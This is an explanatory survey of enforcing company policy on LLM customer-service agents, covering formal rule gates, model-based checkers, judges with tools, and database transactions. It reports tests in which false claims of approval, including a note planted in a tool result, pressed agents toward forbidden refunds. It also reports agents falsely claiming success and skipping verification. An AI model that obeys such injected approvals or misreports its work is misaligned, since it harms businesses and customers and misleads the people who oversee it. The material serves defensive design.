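*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a system named PCAS in the paper's earlier February 2026 version. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result, and notes which earlier events may have influenced each later one. A rule for cancellations denies the call if the agent has looked up the reservation and the result does not show that the customer may cancel.

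For the airline, FORGE takes the reservation's details from the agent's own lookup. A separate rule rejects any cancellation without such a lookup, so the agent cannot avoid the check by skipping the lookup. The monitor needs no database connection, but the details it uses may be several minutes old.

FORGE guarantees that a call its rules deny never runs, provided it intercepts every call and its recorded facts are right. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now several releases old, ran each task four times with FORGE and four times without it. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points on the airline tasks, while Gemini lost 1.5. As in Reddy and colleagues' test, the gain came from the tasks where a call was blocked. A typical check took less than a millisecond.

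| Approach | What the check reads | What it guarantees | Who checks the rules | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written functions (Reddy and colleagues) | Arguments, database | Calls the code rejects do not run, but a crash lets the call through | The people who write them | Airline success 29.6% to 42.0% |
| ToolGuard (Zwerdling and colleagues) | Arguments, conversation, lookups | Calls the code rejects do not run | An expert, optionally | Success 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 tasks |
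| Z3 solver (Winston and colleagues) | Values a model extracts from the conversation and arguments | The verdict follows from the constraints and those values | The researchers, who corrected them by hand | Invalid writes from about half to 29% |
| *LEANGUARD* | Snapshot of records, event log, confirmations | Proof that only calls the formal rules allow can run | The researchers, who corrected a model's draft by hand | Forbidden writes from 33 to 0, success 72.7% to 70.9% |
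| FORGE | Messages, tool calls and results, user identity | Calls the rules deny do not run | Whoever writes or translates the policy | Airline success 74.7% to 81.5% |

The success rates in the last column come from different agents and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of these tests compares hand-written functions with a proved gate on the same agent. Most shops can reasonably start with short functions that a colleague can read. A formal language becomes more useful when rules depend on the order of earlier events or interact in ways that are hard to test.

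### Whether the rules match the policy

A proof that code follows a rule does not show that the rule matches the policy. Winston and colleagues ran into this with the cancellation rule. They tried four ways of translating the airline's policy. Simple prompting produced code that did not run, and a loop that repaired the errors produced code that left out many rules. A commercial tool, Automated Reasoning in AWS Bedrock, then generated about 600 lines. According to a language-model judge, these covered about 95% of the policy. They included this constraint:

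booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed

The arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". The constraint therefore does not restrict older bookings at all. For SI5UKW, the solver receives "not booked within 24 hours" and "cancellation allowed". These do not contradict each other, so it permits a cancellation that the airline forbids. The solver has made no mistake. The rule should have been an equivalence:

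cancellation allowed ↔ booked within 24 hours, or cancelled by the airline, or business class, or insured with a covered reason

Now all four conditions on the right are false for SI5UKW, so "cancellation allowed" must be false too, and the solver finds the contradiction. Policies often leave this "only if" unstated because human readers assume it. For their final version, Winston and colleagues changed the prompts, reviewed the constraints by hand, and fixed those that turned out to be too loose when they ran the benchmark.

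Careful translators can also interpret the same policy sentence differently. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change. FORGE's airline rule accepts a confirmation anywhere in the customer's earlier messages and does not tie it to a particular booking. *NOMOS* lets each confirmation cover one write. *LEANGUARD* ties each confirmation to the exact call and the current state of the records, and lets the agent use it only once. If a customer has confirmed one cancellation, FORGE's confirmation rule would let the agent cancel a second booking without asking again, and the other two would not. Each gate could enforce its own version perfectly, so the company has to decide which version it meant.

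*LEANGUARD* examines 88 episodes that a language-model judge flagged even though the gate had allowed every call. Some flags were the judge's mistakes. Others pointed to requirements missing from the Lean policy, such as a limit on the total extra data a phone customer may buy. In a few cases, the record of the customer's confirmation was wrong. Two rules were also stricter than the benchmark's policy. One of them blocks repeated changes to a retail order, which may partly explain why retail was the only domain where success fell with the gate and feedback, by 7.9 points.

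Benchmark scores are a poor way to find such errors. FORGE found 17 runs in which an agent without a gate opened product data before verifying the customer, which the shop's policy forbids. Of these, 13 had received full marks. A gate without that rule would have scored just as well on those runs.

Some errors in rules can be found without running an agent. *NOMOS* tests each candidate rule for defects, such as whether any call could ever satisfy it. With all these tests switched off, most of the rules it accepted were defective. Replaying recorded runs can then find rules that are too strict, but it misses rules that are too loose because they don't block any calls.

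To find rules that are too loose, a builder needs test cases that the gate should reject. For the cancellation rule, these could include a booking for each condition that meets only that condition, a booking that meets none, and a booking made this morning on which the customer has already flown. The faulty 24-hour constraint passes every test that uses a permitted booking, so its fault appears only in the first test that uses a forbidden one.

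## Model-based checkers that read the conversation or query records

The airline's cancellation gate has to refer insured customers to another checker because they give their reason for cancelling in the conversation, in their own words. A program could search for keywords like "ill" or "hospital". The airline rules published for FORGE's earlier version use keyword lists, but *PolicyGuard* points out that these lists fail when a customer words the same reason differently.

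A *model-based checker* is a gate or judge whose verdict comes from a language model, so it doesn't depend on exact wording. It suits questions such as these:

- Did the customer agree after seeing the full price, or before?
- Did the agent offer travel insurance, and did the customer answer?
- Does the insurance cover the reason the customer gave?
- Would this write rule out something else the customer wants?

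The last question comes from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), which describes a prompt that makes the agent reconsider each write before making it. One of its examples is returning an order when the customer also wants an exchange on it.

A conversation can also seem to prove something that it doesn't. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, gives an example from a simulated bank. The agent asks a customer for her date of birth and address, and she supplies them. In an altered copy of the run, the dialogue is the same but the agent never makes the call that records the verification. A program written by an ordinary coding agent accepts the dialogue as proof of verification, while the one written by Veritas requires the database entry. A builder should tell a model-based checker which conditions the conversation can prove.

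### How PolicyGuard checks a write

The checker in *PolicyGuard* (June 2026) runs before every write and ignores reads. It makes one request to a language model, which receives:

- the pending call and its arguments
- the company's policy
- a checklist for the tool in question
- the messages and tool results so far

The checklist for a booking includes fixed limits, such as a maximum of five passengers. It also requires the agent to have searched for flights, offered insurance and obtained an explicit yes from the customer. The customer must give that yes after seeing the full booking summary, so an earlier "sounds good" does not count.

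The model marks each item as met or not met, then returns pass or block. If it returns block, the tool does not run, and the model writes one to three sentences on what is missing and what the agent should do next. The agent receives this message as an error. For example, if the agent tries to book without mentioning insurance, the message is an instruction to offer insurance first.

The prompt also contains the instruction "Only trust values confirmed by tool call results". A customer's claim to be a gold member doesn't count until a lookup confirms it.

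A language model also writes the checklists, once per company. When the researchers compared the airline's checklists with the policy by hand, the checklists covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and 8 partially, and omitted the ban on changing cabin after part of the trip. One free-bag allowance was also wrong. The main version of the checker therefore treats the policy text as the authority and the checklist as a guide. When the researchers removed the policy text and made every checklist item binding, the checker blocked 60% of attempted writes instead of 44%, and success on tasks that call for a permitted change fell from 44% to 29%.

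### Results on the airline tasks

Three agents each ran the 50 airline tasks four times, and each agent's checker used the same model as the agent. The table shows pass^4 (success in all four runs) and the share of attempted writes that each gate blocked.

| Agent | pass^4, no gate | With PolicyGuard | With ToolGuard | Writes PolicyGuard blocked | Writes ToolGuard blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
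| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% | 52% | 44% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 58% | 37% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 44% | 58% | 71% |

PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by 12, 6 and 12 points. The size of each gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2 to 24 points for GPT-5.4 and 0 to 26 for Gemini, but the pooled result is unlikely to be due to chance.

With the PolicyGuard checker, the three agents gained a net 15 tasks, 13 of which called for a refusal. Every agent using the checker handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in all four runs. The net gain of two on the 26 tasks that call for a permitted change could easily be chance.

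ToolGuard, which generates code from the policy, did worse on permitted changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed 5 of those 26 tasks with ToolGuard, down from 13. In this test, ToolGuard's code did not receive the conversation, so it could not check consent directly.

PolicyGuard also blocked many writes, stopping between 36% and 55% of attempts on tasks that call for a permitted change. Some of these blocks were correct, because an agent can attempt a permitted change before asking for confirmation. Others were clearly wrong. With Gemini as the checker, PolicyGuard rejected a message in which the customer explicitly agreed to both the changes and the payment, because the checker insisted on a bare "yes". The agent passed that task in all four runs without the checker but only once with it.

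The researchers also tried returning each pending write to GPT-5.4 for a second look, with the same policy and checklist but no separate checker. This raised pass^4 by 4 points, compared with 12 points with the separate checker. The difference is four tasks out of 50 with a single model, so it is only weak evidence that a separate checker works better than a second look.

In retail and telecom, GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard passed just one more of the 114 tasks in each domain. Few retail tasks call for a refusal. In telecom, much of the work is guiding the customer through repairs, with no write for the checker to examine.

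On the airline tasks, the checker added about 1 to 2 cents and 13 to 45 seconds per task. Using GPT-5.4 mini to check GPT-5.4 shortened the typical check from 8 seconds to under 3 but halved the gain in pass^4.

### The effect of removing the dialogue

To test how much the conversation mattered, the researchers took a version of the checker that had the policy text but no checklist and removed all messages from its input, leaving the tool calls and results. None of the 104 runs that called for a permitted change succeeded, compared with 26% when the checker could read the messages.

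On the refusal tasks, the checker without dialogue was correct in 99% of runs, compared with 96% for the checker with dialogue. It had to confirm the customer's consent but could not see any messages, so it had no basis for approving a legitimate change. A test set consisting mostly of refusals would have made this checker look excellent.

The experiment shows that a checker responsible for consent needs to read the conversation. A checker that leaves consent to another check might still work well from tool results alone. The version used here was also weak to begin with. According to Kang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43% of the same runs with no checker.

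### What PolicyGuard cannot see

PolicyGuard makes no queries of its own, so it sees only the records that the agent has read. If the agent never looked up the return status of order 4821, the checker should block the refund and request the lookup, but it can do so only if it detects that the lookup is missing. On tasks that called for a permitted change, the share of writes made without a required lookup fell from 34% to 29% for GPT-5.4 when a checker was added, and from 15% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

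On the refusal tasks, PolicyGuard approved two attempted writes, and both were invalid. In one, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card with a $200 balance covered a fare difference of $192. In the other, it accepted that a flight existed on the requested date. The airline's tools rejected both calls, so no harm resulted, but more permissive tools might have carried them out.

One remedy is to make the checker cite a tool result for every fact it relies on. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a system in which every claim in a report must cite a completed read or a saved copy of the database's structure. A program looks up each citation in the run's log and rejects those it can't find. This would catch a checker that cites a lookup it never made, though the checker could still misread the result of a real lookup.

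The researchers also tested PolicyGuard against three kinds of false approval on the 24 refusal tasks.

| False approval | Tasks passed in all four runs, no checker | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 |
| The customer says a supervisor approved the request | 18 | 21 |
| The customer says the required steps are already complete | 17 | 23 |
| A note in a lookup result says an administrator approved it | 16 | 22 |

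The planted note is the most worrying, because it arrives in a tool result, and the checker is prompted to trust tool results. A write reached the airline's tools in 2 of 96 runs with the checker and 11 of 96 without it. The checker did not follow the note in either of the 2 runs, but the test used only one style of note. A safer design would have a program extract fixed fields, such as status, balance and date, and leave free text out of the evidence for eligibility.

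### Giving the checker its own tools

A checker with its own tools can look up a fact that the agent never read. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs, covering web research, files, databases and office programs. For all tasks except web research, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, which the checker could then inspect.

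Each judge was scored by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the runs a judge passed that were correct, and recall is the share of correct runs that it passed. Averaged over all task types, tools raised F1 from 59% to 72% for GPT-5 mini and from 64% to 77% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The largest gains came from office programs. The tasks closest to business records used a Postgres database, and there the benefit was smaller:

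| Judge on the database tasks | F1 | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, recorded run only | 66% | 46% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini with tools | 67% | 35% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, recorded run only | 66% | 70% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools | 73% | 57% | 6% |

About half of these runs were good, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of about 64%. The share of bad runs passed is therefore more informative than F1. Tools reduced that share by 11 to 13 points, but DeepSeek still passed more than half of the bad runs when it had access to the database. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, matched DeepSeek's F1 of 73% without any tools.

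Shi and colleagues also sorted DeepSeek's remaining errors by cause. On the database tasks, about 9% came from making no query or using the wrong tool, 49% from misreading what the tool returned, and 42% from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini did better on average at medium effort than at low or high effort, and DeepSeek scored about the same with and without extended reasoning.

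These models are old, so their error rates may not carry over to current ones. A builder can measure a current checker's error rate by testing it on cases where a single query would return the record that decides the case.

### From the final screen to active probing

A checker with tools also has to decide when to use them. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe VAGEN, a checker for agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. It starts with the cheapest evidence and continues only if the answer is still unclear:

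1. It reads the task, a summary of the agent's actions and the final screenshot.
2. It opens earlier screenshots that look relevant.
3. It inspects the computer itself by running commands or clicking through menus.

The summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions, which may contain mistakes.

In one example, a user asks the agent to switch on "Do Not Disturb". The agent clicks the switch, the menu closes, and the agent reports success. The final screenshot shows only the desktop. VAGEN looks at the earlier screenshots, finds nothing conclusive, and opens the menu, where the switch is still off.

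VAGEN's verdict was right for 93% of runs on 361 desktop tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and checker. Human reviewers determined the correct verdict for runs that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failed. With the same model, a judge given only the task and the final screenshot was right for 74% of runs, and one given the action history and the last 15 screenshots was right for 85%.

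A further test used the benchmark's less reliable automatic labels. Removing the tools for probing, the third stage, lowered accuracy from 83% to 79%. It also cut the average check from 17 steps to 6 and more than halved the text the model generated.

A refund is much easier to check, because a single query gives the return status. The checker should also consult the evidence in a different order. The easiest evidence to get on order 4821 is the customer's message, and a checker that stops as soon as the evidence looks convincing might accept "I posted it on Monday" without querying the database. The builder should make that query compulsory for any condition that depends on a record.

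### How lookups go wrong

A checker can query the wrong record, particularly if it searches by name. For a pending refund, the program that runs the check can take the order number from the refund call and fetch that order's record itself, so the language model can't choose another order or skip the query.

A checker that runs after the write can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct record. A refund of 127 dollars in the ledger, for example, may have been there before the agent started. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore requires evidence that the agent made the change, and checks that protected fields stayed the same. *VeriCUA* (2026) saves a phone app's data before the agent starts, so that its checker can compare the data before and after the run.

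Sometimes a lookup returns bad data. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes tests in which tools give agents corrupted results without reporting an error, and in some of them a repeated lookup may also be corrupted. Querying the same faulty copy of the data again is therefore poor confirmation. A checker for large refunds might instead compare the shop's records with the payment company's.

Misreading is harder to prevent. In one case from Shi and colleagues, the agent was asked to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found every pair and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but passed the run because the agent's reading was "defensible and consistent". In another case, the judge found that a required file did not exist and concluded that the run had failed, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Builders should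 test both the model and the program that extracts its verdict.

A checker may also change the records it is supposed to inspect. Cui and colleagues instructed VAGEN not to write anything when several checks shared one computer, and used a second model to enforce this. They still recommend running such checkers in an isolated environment with limited permissions. *VeriCUA* enforces the restriction in code. Its checker can use only a fixed list of read commands, and a program compares digests (short fingerprints) of the relevant data from before and after the check. For a shop, the simplest protection is a read-only database account.

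### Guiding the whole workflow

PolicyGuard acts only when the agent attempts a write, which may be too late if the agent has already given the customer wrong instructions. The same researchers later built POLICYGUIDE (August 2026), which turns the company's policy into a graph of steps and checks the agent's progress each time the customer replies.

A language model writes the graph once, and people check it. During a conversation, a second model moves through the graph for each open request, from the last saved position to the first step the agent has not completed, and prompts the agent to do that step next. A program, not the model, stores the position and the list of writes currently allowed.

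Kang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker. The table again shows pass^4.

| Domain | No checker | PolicyGuard | POLICYGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

Only the telecom gain over PolicyGuard is clear, perhaps because the telecom policy more often prescribes an order of steps. The researchers counted 27 such requirements out of 50 for telecom, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for the shop. A telecom agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and then check that the change worked. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the share of runs with both the right result and the right procedure rose from 18% to 56%.

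Putting the graph in the agent's own instructions, with no separate checker, raised pass^4 on those telecom tasks from 25% to only 33% and lowered it on 40 retail tasks from 58% to 35%. So the benefit seems to come from tracking progress outside the agent as well as from the graph.

POLICYGUIDE was correct in every run on 22 of 24 airline refusal tasks, while PolicyGuard was correct in every run on all 24. But POLICYGUIDE did better in a separate test where customers used false claims to press for forbidden changes. These customers succeeded in 9% of runs with POLICYGUIDE, 13% with PolicyGuard and 20% with no checker.

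However, POLICYGUIDE can still let unauthorized writes through. It intercepts only the first one after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call can get through. It also lets the agent continue if the checker crashes. A company that moves money would need to add a gate that blocks every unauthorized attempt.

The checker also cost between 34 and 56 cents per task, and conversations took more than five times as long. The average retail task went from 35 seconds to over three minutes. The added cost and delay may be acceptable for a long technical repair but are hard to justify for a simple refund.

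### Who should check what on order 4821

The conditions for the refund need different kinds of evidence, so a shop can divide them among code, a language model and a person:

| Condition | Who checks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is within what the customer paid | Code | The call and the payment record |
| The return has arrived | Code | The return status |
| The customer agreed to the amount after seeing it | Language model | The conversation |
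| The box contained the goods | A person | The box itself |

Code checks should run first because they are fast and cheap. While the return status is "not_shipped", the code rejects the refund, so the shop doesn't need to call a language model.

Suppose the parcel then arrives without the charger, and the shop's policy allows a 12-dollar deduction. Code confirms the new status and the 115-dollar refund. The language model checks whether the customer agreed to 115 dollars after the agent stated that figure. If the customer agreed only to "a refund", the model blocks the call and prompts the agent to ask again.

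The model's approval should never override a rejection by code, or a persuasive customer could get the model to approve a request that the return status rules out. If a manager may grant exceptions, the shop can store each one as a record that code can check.

Suppose the warehouse logs the box as empty, and the customer insists the goods were inside. The records show what each side reported, but not what happened to the goods. A person has to decide, perhaps after checking the box's weight or photographs of it.

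The reviewer should not have to read the whole log. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only 25% of the 1,177 steps contained evidence needed to verify the answer. They built a tool that picks out the relevant pages and lets the reviewer interact with them. In a study with 14 people, it reduced the time spent on tasks that participants completed correctly. The tool found only 86% of the evidence pages, so reviewers still need access to the full log. For the disputed box, the reviewer could start with the pending refund, the warehouse's entry, the customer's messages and the one condition still in doubt.

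## Verifying the transaction when it is written and afterwards

A gate can let a wrong refund through even when it reads the right record and applies the right rule, because the record may change between the check and the write.

### Two refunds that are each correct

Suppose a customer has received order 4821 and is complaining about the goods to agents in two chat windows. In each, an agent agrees to a partial refund of 80 dollars as gift-card credit. The customer paid 127 dollars, so total refunds on the order cannot exceed that amount. Before each write, a gate reads the live records.

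| Step | First agent's gate | Second agent's gate | Refunded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "0 refunded" | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads "0 refunded" | 0 |
| 3 | 0 + 80 is at most 127, so allows | | 0 |
| 4 | | 0 + 80 is at most 127, so allows | 0 |
| 5 | The tool adds 80 | | 80 |
| 6 | | The tool adds 80 | 160 |

The shop has now refunded 160 dollars on a 127-dollar order. Both gates applied the rule correctly to what they read, and a judge reading either transcript would conclude that the refund was proper. Stripe's limit would have stopped the second refund if both had gone to the card, but the gift-card balance exists only in the shop's database.

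Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this *stale authorization*. In one of their tests, 256 operations competed for limited budgets. Correct enforcement allowed 50, while a plain check followed by a write allowed about 79. Cedar, a separate policy engine, did no better when the application supplied the budget figure.

Agents' work often leaves a gap between checking a record and acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work and found that 56 contained a check that a later change could invalidate. In their test, merging the check and the action into one tool call cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, which makes a conflicting change during the gap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

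The gap between the check and the write causes harm more often when someone deliberately targets it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, ran 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database. When they forced a change into the gap, a separate check and write was unsafe in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. When other programs made changes at random times, the rate was at most 0.2%. A shop with honest customers may rarely see this error, but a dishonest customer can use two chat windows to try repeatedly to cause it.

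### Closing the gap

The database has to treat the check and the write as one step. Both must be in the same *transaction*, a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. This may not be enough, because under PostgreSQL's default settings two transactions can both read "0 refunded" before either finishes. The shop can prevent this in several ways.

**A condition inside the write.** If the order's row holds a running total, the tool can test the limit in the same statement that raises the total:

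```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 80
WHERE id = 4821
  AND refunded + 80 <= paid;
```

The first refund raises the total to 80. The second waits for the first to finish, then tests the condition against the new total. Because it would raise the total to 160, which is more than 127, the second refund changes nothing and the tool returns an error. The gift-card credit belongs in the same transaction as the refund, so that if the refund fails, the credit does too.

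**A lock.** Many shops store each refund as a row in a separate table, so there is no single total to test. Adding up that table inside the write does not solve the problem, because each transaction can miss a refund that the other has not yet committed. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which one program deletes a stored file while another adds a reference to it in a different table. When the two overlapped, a condition that looked in the other table still allowed the wrong deletion in all 100 trials. Locking a shared row first prevented it in all 100 and added about 0.2 milliseconds. For the refund, the steps are:

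1. Start a transaction and lock the row for order 4821.
2. Add up the refunds already made on the order.
3. If the sum plus 80 is more than 127, cancel the transaction.
4. Otherwise, add the refund and the gift-card credit.
5. Commit the transaction, which releases the lock.

The second agent's call waits at step 1 and finds 80 dollars at step 2. This works only if every program that writes refunds takes the same lock, including the one that human staff use.

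**A version number** on the order's row goes up with every change. Both gates read version 17. The first write requires version 17 and sets it to 18. The second also requires 17, so it fails, and the agent has to read the order again and finds that only 47 dollars are left. Harmless changes, such as a new delivery note, also raise the version and can block a write. In Zheng and colleagues' forced trials, version checks blocked 80% of the writes that came after a harmless change, while conditions on the relevant fields blocked none.

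The version number must come from the program that served the read. When it came from the model's call instead, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 44% of its calls, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

PostgreSQL can also check for conflicts itself in its "serializable" mode. If it finds one, it cancels one of the two transactions and the application tries again. This took a median of 0.68 milliseconds in the same test, compared with 0.19 milliseconds for a condition inside the write. Both are negligible next to the time a language model call takes.

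A lock is a poor choice when a manager takes an hour to decide on an exception, because everything else on that order has to wait. Peng and Wu describe two alternatives. The shop can reserve the 80 dollars when it asks for approval, leaving 47 for any other refund, and release the 80 if the manager says no. Or it can check the records again after the manager approves, but then it may have to refuse a refund the manager allowed.

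When a write fails, the agent needs to know why. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models notices of failed writes in cases where no retry was safe. The models retried 48% of the time when the notice reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, but 1.6% of the time when it gave the failed condition and the current value.

### Retries that pay twice

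A single agent can also pay twice. Suppose it requests a refund of 50 dollars, the server pays, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees an error and requests the refund again. The total is now 100 dollars, still under 127, so no limit on the order stops the second payment.

The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the caller sends with the request. The server carries out at most one write for each key. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design in which the server stores the key in the same transaction as the write, in a column that allows no duplicates. A retry can then meet three situations:

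- The first call succeeded, so the server returns the original receipt and pays nothing.
- The first call failed and its key vanished with it, so the retry goes ahead.
- The key exists but the contents differ, for example because the agent changed the amount, so the server rejects the call.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its arguments and a time interval. A retry in the next interval would get a new key and issue the refund again, and two genuine refunds of the same amount within one interval would share a key. It is safer for a program to assign a key when the agent first proposes the refund and to reuse it for every retry.

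When a tool does not accept such keys, the agent's software can look up whether the first call worked before it tries again. In a simulation with frequent faults, this lookup, together with keys, reduced the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20% on a task that included sending a customer one welcome message. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit because the other agent was told to retry without checking. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. A lookup can miss a new record that is not yet visible, so Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues allow a third answer, "unknown", after which the software waits and looks again.

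### What database constraints can express

A company can put some rules into the database itself, where they apply to every agent, tool and employee. This covers more than a self-enforcing tool, which checks only the calls that pass through it.

| Rule | Can an ordinary constraint express it? |
|---|---|
| A refund is more than zero | Yes, with a check on the refund's row |
| A refund belongs to an existing order | Yes, with a foreign key, which requires a matching row in another table |
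| Each idempotency key occurs once | Yes, with a uniqueness constraint |
| Refunds do not exceed the payment | Yes, if the order's row holds both totals |
| No refund before the return arrives | Yes, if the order's row holds the refund total and the return status |
| The customer agreed to the amount | Only if the company stores the agreement as a record |
| An expense was copied from a real receipt | No, a foreign key shows only that the receipt exists |

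In most databases, a check constraint can read only the row being changed, so whether it can enforce the fourth and fifth rules depends on how the company arranges its tables. If one row holds both the refunded and paid totals, `CHECK (refunded <= paid)` stops the second 80-dollar refund even if both gates have approved it.

The database has to do the addition, as in the statement above. If each tool instead reads the old total, adds 80 itself and writes back "80", both writes satisfy the constraint, but the record shows 80 dollars refunded when the customer has received 160.

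A company can also write *triggers*, small programs that the database runs on each write and that can read other tables. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes triggers as hard to combine and maintain. Also, a trigger on an expense receives the values in the new row, but not a list of the records the query used to produce them.

### Data Flow Control and the meal deduction

Summers and Wu, at Columbia University, built Data Flow Control for rules about where data comes from. Their main example is an agent that prepares a tax return. It reads a table of receipts and fills in a table of expenses, including the percentage of each expense to deduct as a business cost. American tax law generally limits the deduction for meals to 50%. If the agent deducts the full price of a steak dinner, the row it writes looks normal because the word "Meal" appears only in the receipts table.

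DAPLab, the Columbia research group behind the project, writes the rule in four clauses:

| Clause | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `SOURCE` | `Receipts` | The rule applies only to queries that read receipts |
| `SINK` | `Expenses` | It applies only if the query also writes expenses |
| `CONSTRAINT` | `Receipts.cat != 'Meal' or Expenses.biz_use <= 50%` | Each new expense must either come from a receipt that is not for a meal or have a business share of at most 50% |
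| `ON FAIL` | `REMOVE` | The system removes any expense that fails, and the agent gets a warning |

To apply the rule, the system needs to know which receipt each expense came from. Databases that record this for every row can become many times slower. Data Flow Control instead rewrites the agent's query to carry the receipt's category along and check it before writing. In a standard benchmark, a query that took 100 milliseconds took 100.11 with a rule attached. The method works on five database systems, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server.

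With only the meal rule, an agent could avoid the check by reading the receipts in one query and typing the values into a second query that doesn't mention the receipts table. A companion rule prevents this by marking receipts as a required source, so the database rejects any expense that the query did not derive from a receipt, even if its values are correct. The published system checks only one query at a time, and DAPLab is still working on data that passes through an intermediate table. *Environment Steering* (2026) applies the approach to agents.

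DAPLab also asked two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model, whether queries broke the meal rule. It tested each model at each level of reasoning effort on ten queries, half of which broke the rule. Accuracy was at most 50%, and each check took seconds. GPT-5.5 got its score by rejecting every query.

DAPLab concludes that language models are unsuitable for this job, but its test supports a narrower conclusion. The models received the rule, the query and the results but, as DAPLab points out, could not see which receipt had produced which expense. A better model would not have known this either. The experiment does not show how well the same models would have done if they had seen the receipt's category beside each expense. With ten queries per setting, a score of 50% is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

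Ordinary constraints and transactions will usually be enough for a refund desk, because its tools run fixed queries that a programmer wrote. Data Flow Control is more useful when the agent writes its own database queries, since nobody can review those in advance.

### Checking the order of steps

Some rules require certain steps before a write. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes "tool sequence guardrails", which check each tool call against a defined workflow. In its example, a transfer has four steps: verify identity, validate the account, approve the transaction, and execute the transfer. Before each call, the guardrail checks that the agent has completed the required earlier steps, that the call fits the current stage, and that the agent has not exceeded a limit on repeats. If the agent tries to execute the transfer before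 approval, the guardrail rejects the call and names the missing step.

American Express gives no test results, so it is unclear how many errors this design prevents. The design also depends on what counts as completing a step. If the guardrail records only that "approve transaction" ran, an approval for $43,650 would also let through a transfer of $51,800, like the one in Rupawalla's simulated bank. The guardrail should therefore record the amount, recipient and result with each step. Barke and Murali suggest a similar rule for confirmations, in which the write must carry the token from the customer's confirmation and no later write may reuse it.

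An agent can complete all four steps in the correct order and still rely on outdated evidence, for example if the account is frozen after the agent validates it. The transfer itself therefore needs to check the account's status inside the transaction.

### Reading the record back

After an agent changes a record, the simplest check is for it to read the record again. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that finds agents that skip this step. AgentPex uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and predict which tool calls the task needs. Model judges then compare the transcript with the rules and the predicted calls.

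In one airline run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel two that conflicted with others. The agent cancelled them and reported success without reopening either reservation. The benchmark gave the run full marks because both cancellations were in the database, but AgentPex flagged the missing lookup. Across 140 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, AgentPex counted 30 skipped verifications.

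These flags are based on AgentPex's expectations, which may differ from the airline's requirements. The lookup after the cancellation came from AgentPex's own predicted plan. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs with full marks, but by far the most common violation was a message that contained both text for the customer and a tool call. AgentPex is also a text-only monitor, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a transcript does not reliably reveal a wrong final state.

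It makes more sense for a program to read the record back after every write than to rely on the agent to remember. The program should compare the order number, amount and destination with those in the approved call. Finding a refund row is weak evidence that the write was correct, since the row may hold the wrong amount or only part of the intended change.

The program can then compare the record with the agent's reply before the customer sees it. If the shop has refunded $115 after deducting the missing charger, and the draft says "your refund of $127 is on its way", the amounts differ, so the reply should not go out. An even simpler method is for the program to fill in the amount and destination from the record and for the agent to write only the rest of the message. This would also have prevented the false report of a $686 refund that Advani describes.

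### Reconciling with outside systems, and reversing mistakes

A refund to a card involves two databases, the shop's and the payment company's, and one transaction normally cannot cover both. A shop can handle this in three steps:

1. It records the refund as "pending", with an idempotency key, and counts it towards the 127-dollar limit.
2. It sends the refund to the payment company with the same key.
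3. It changes the record to "paid" or "failed" when the answer arrives.

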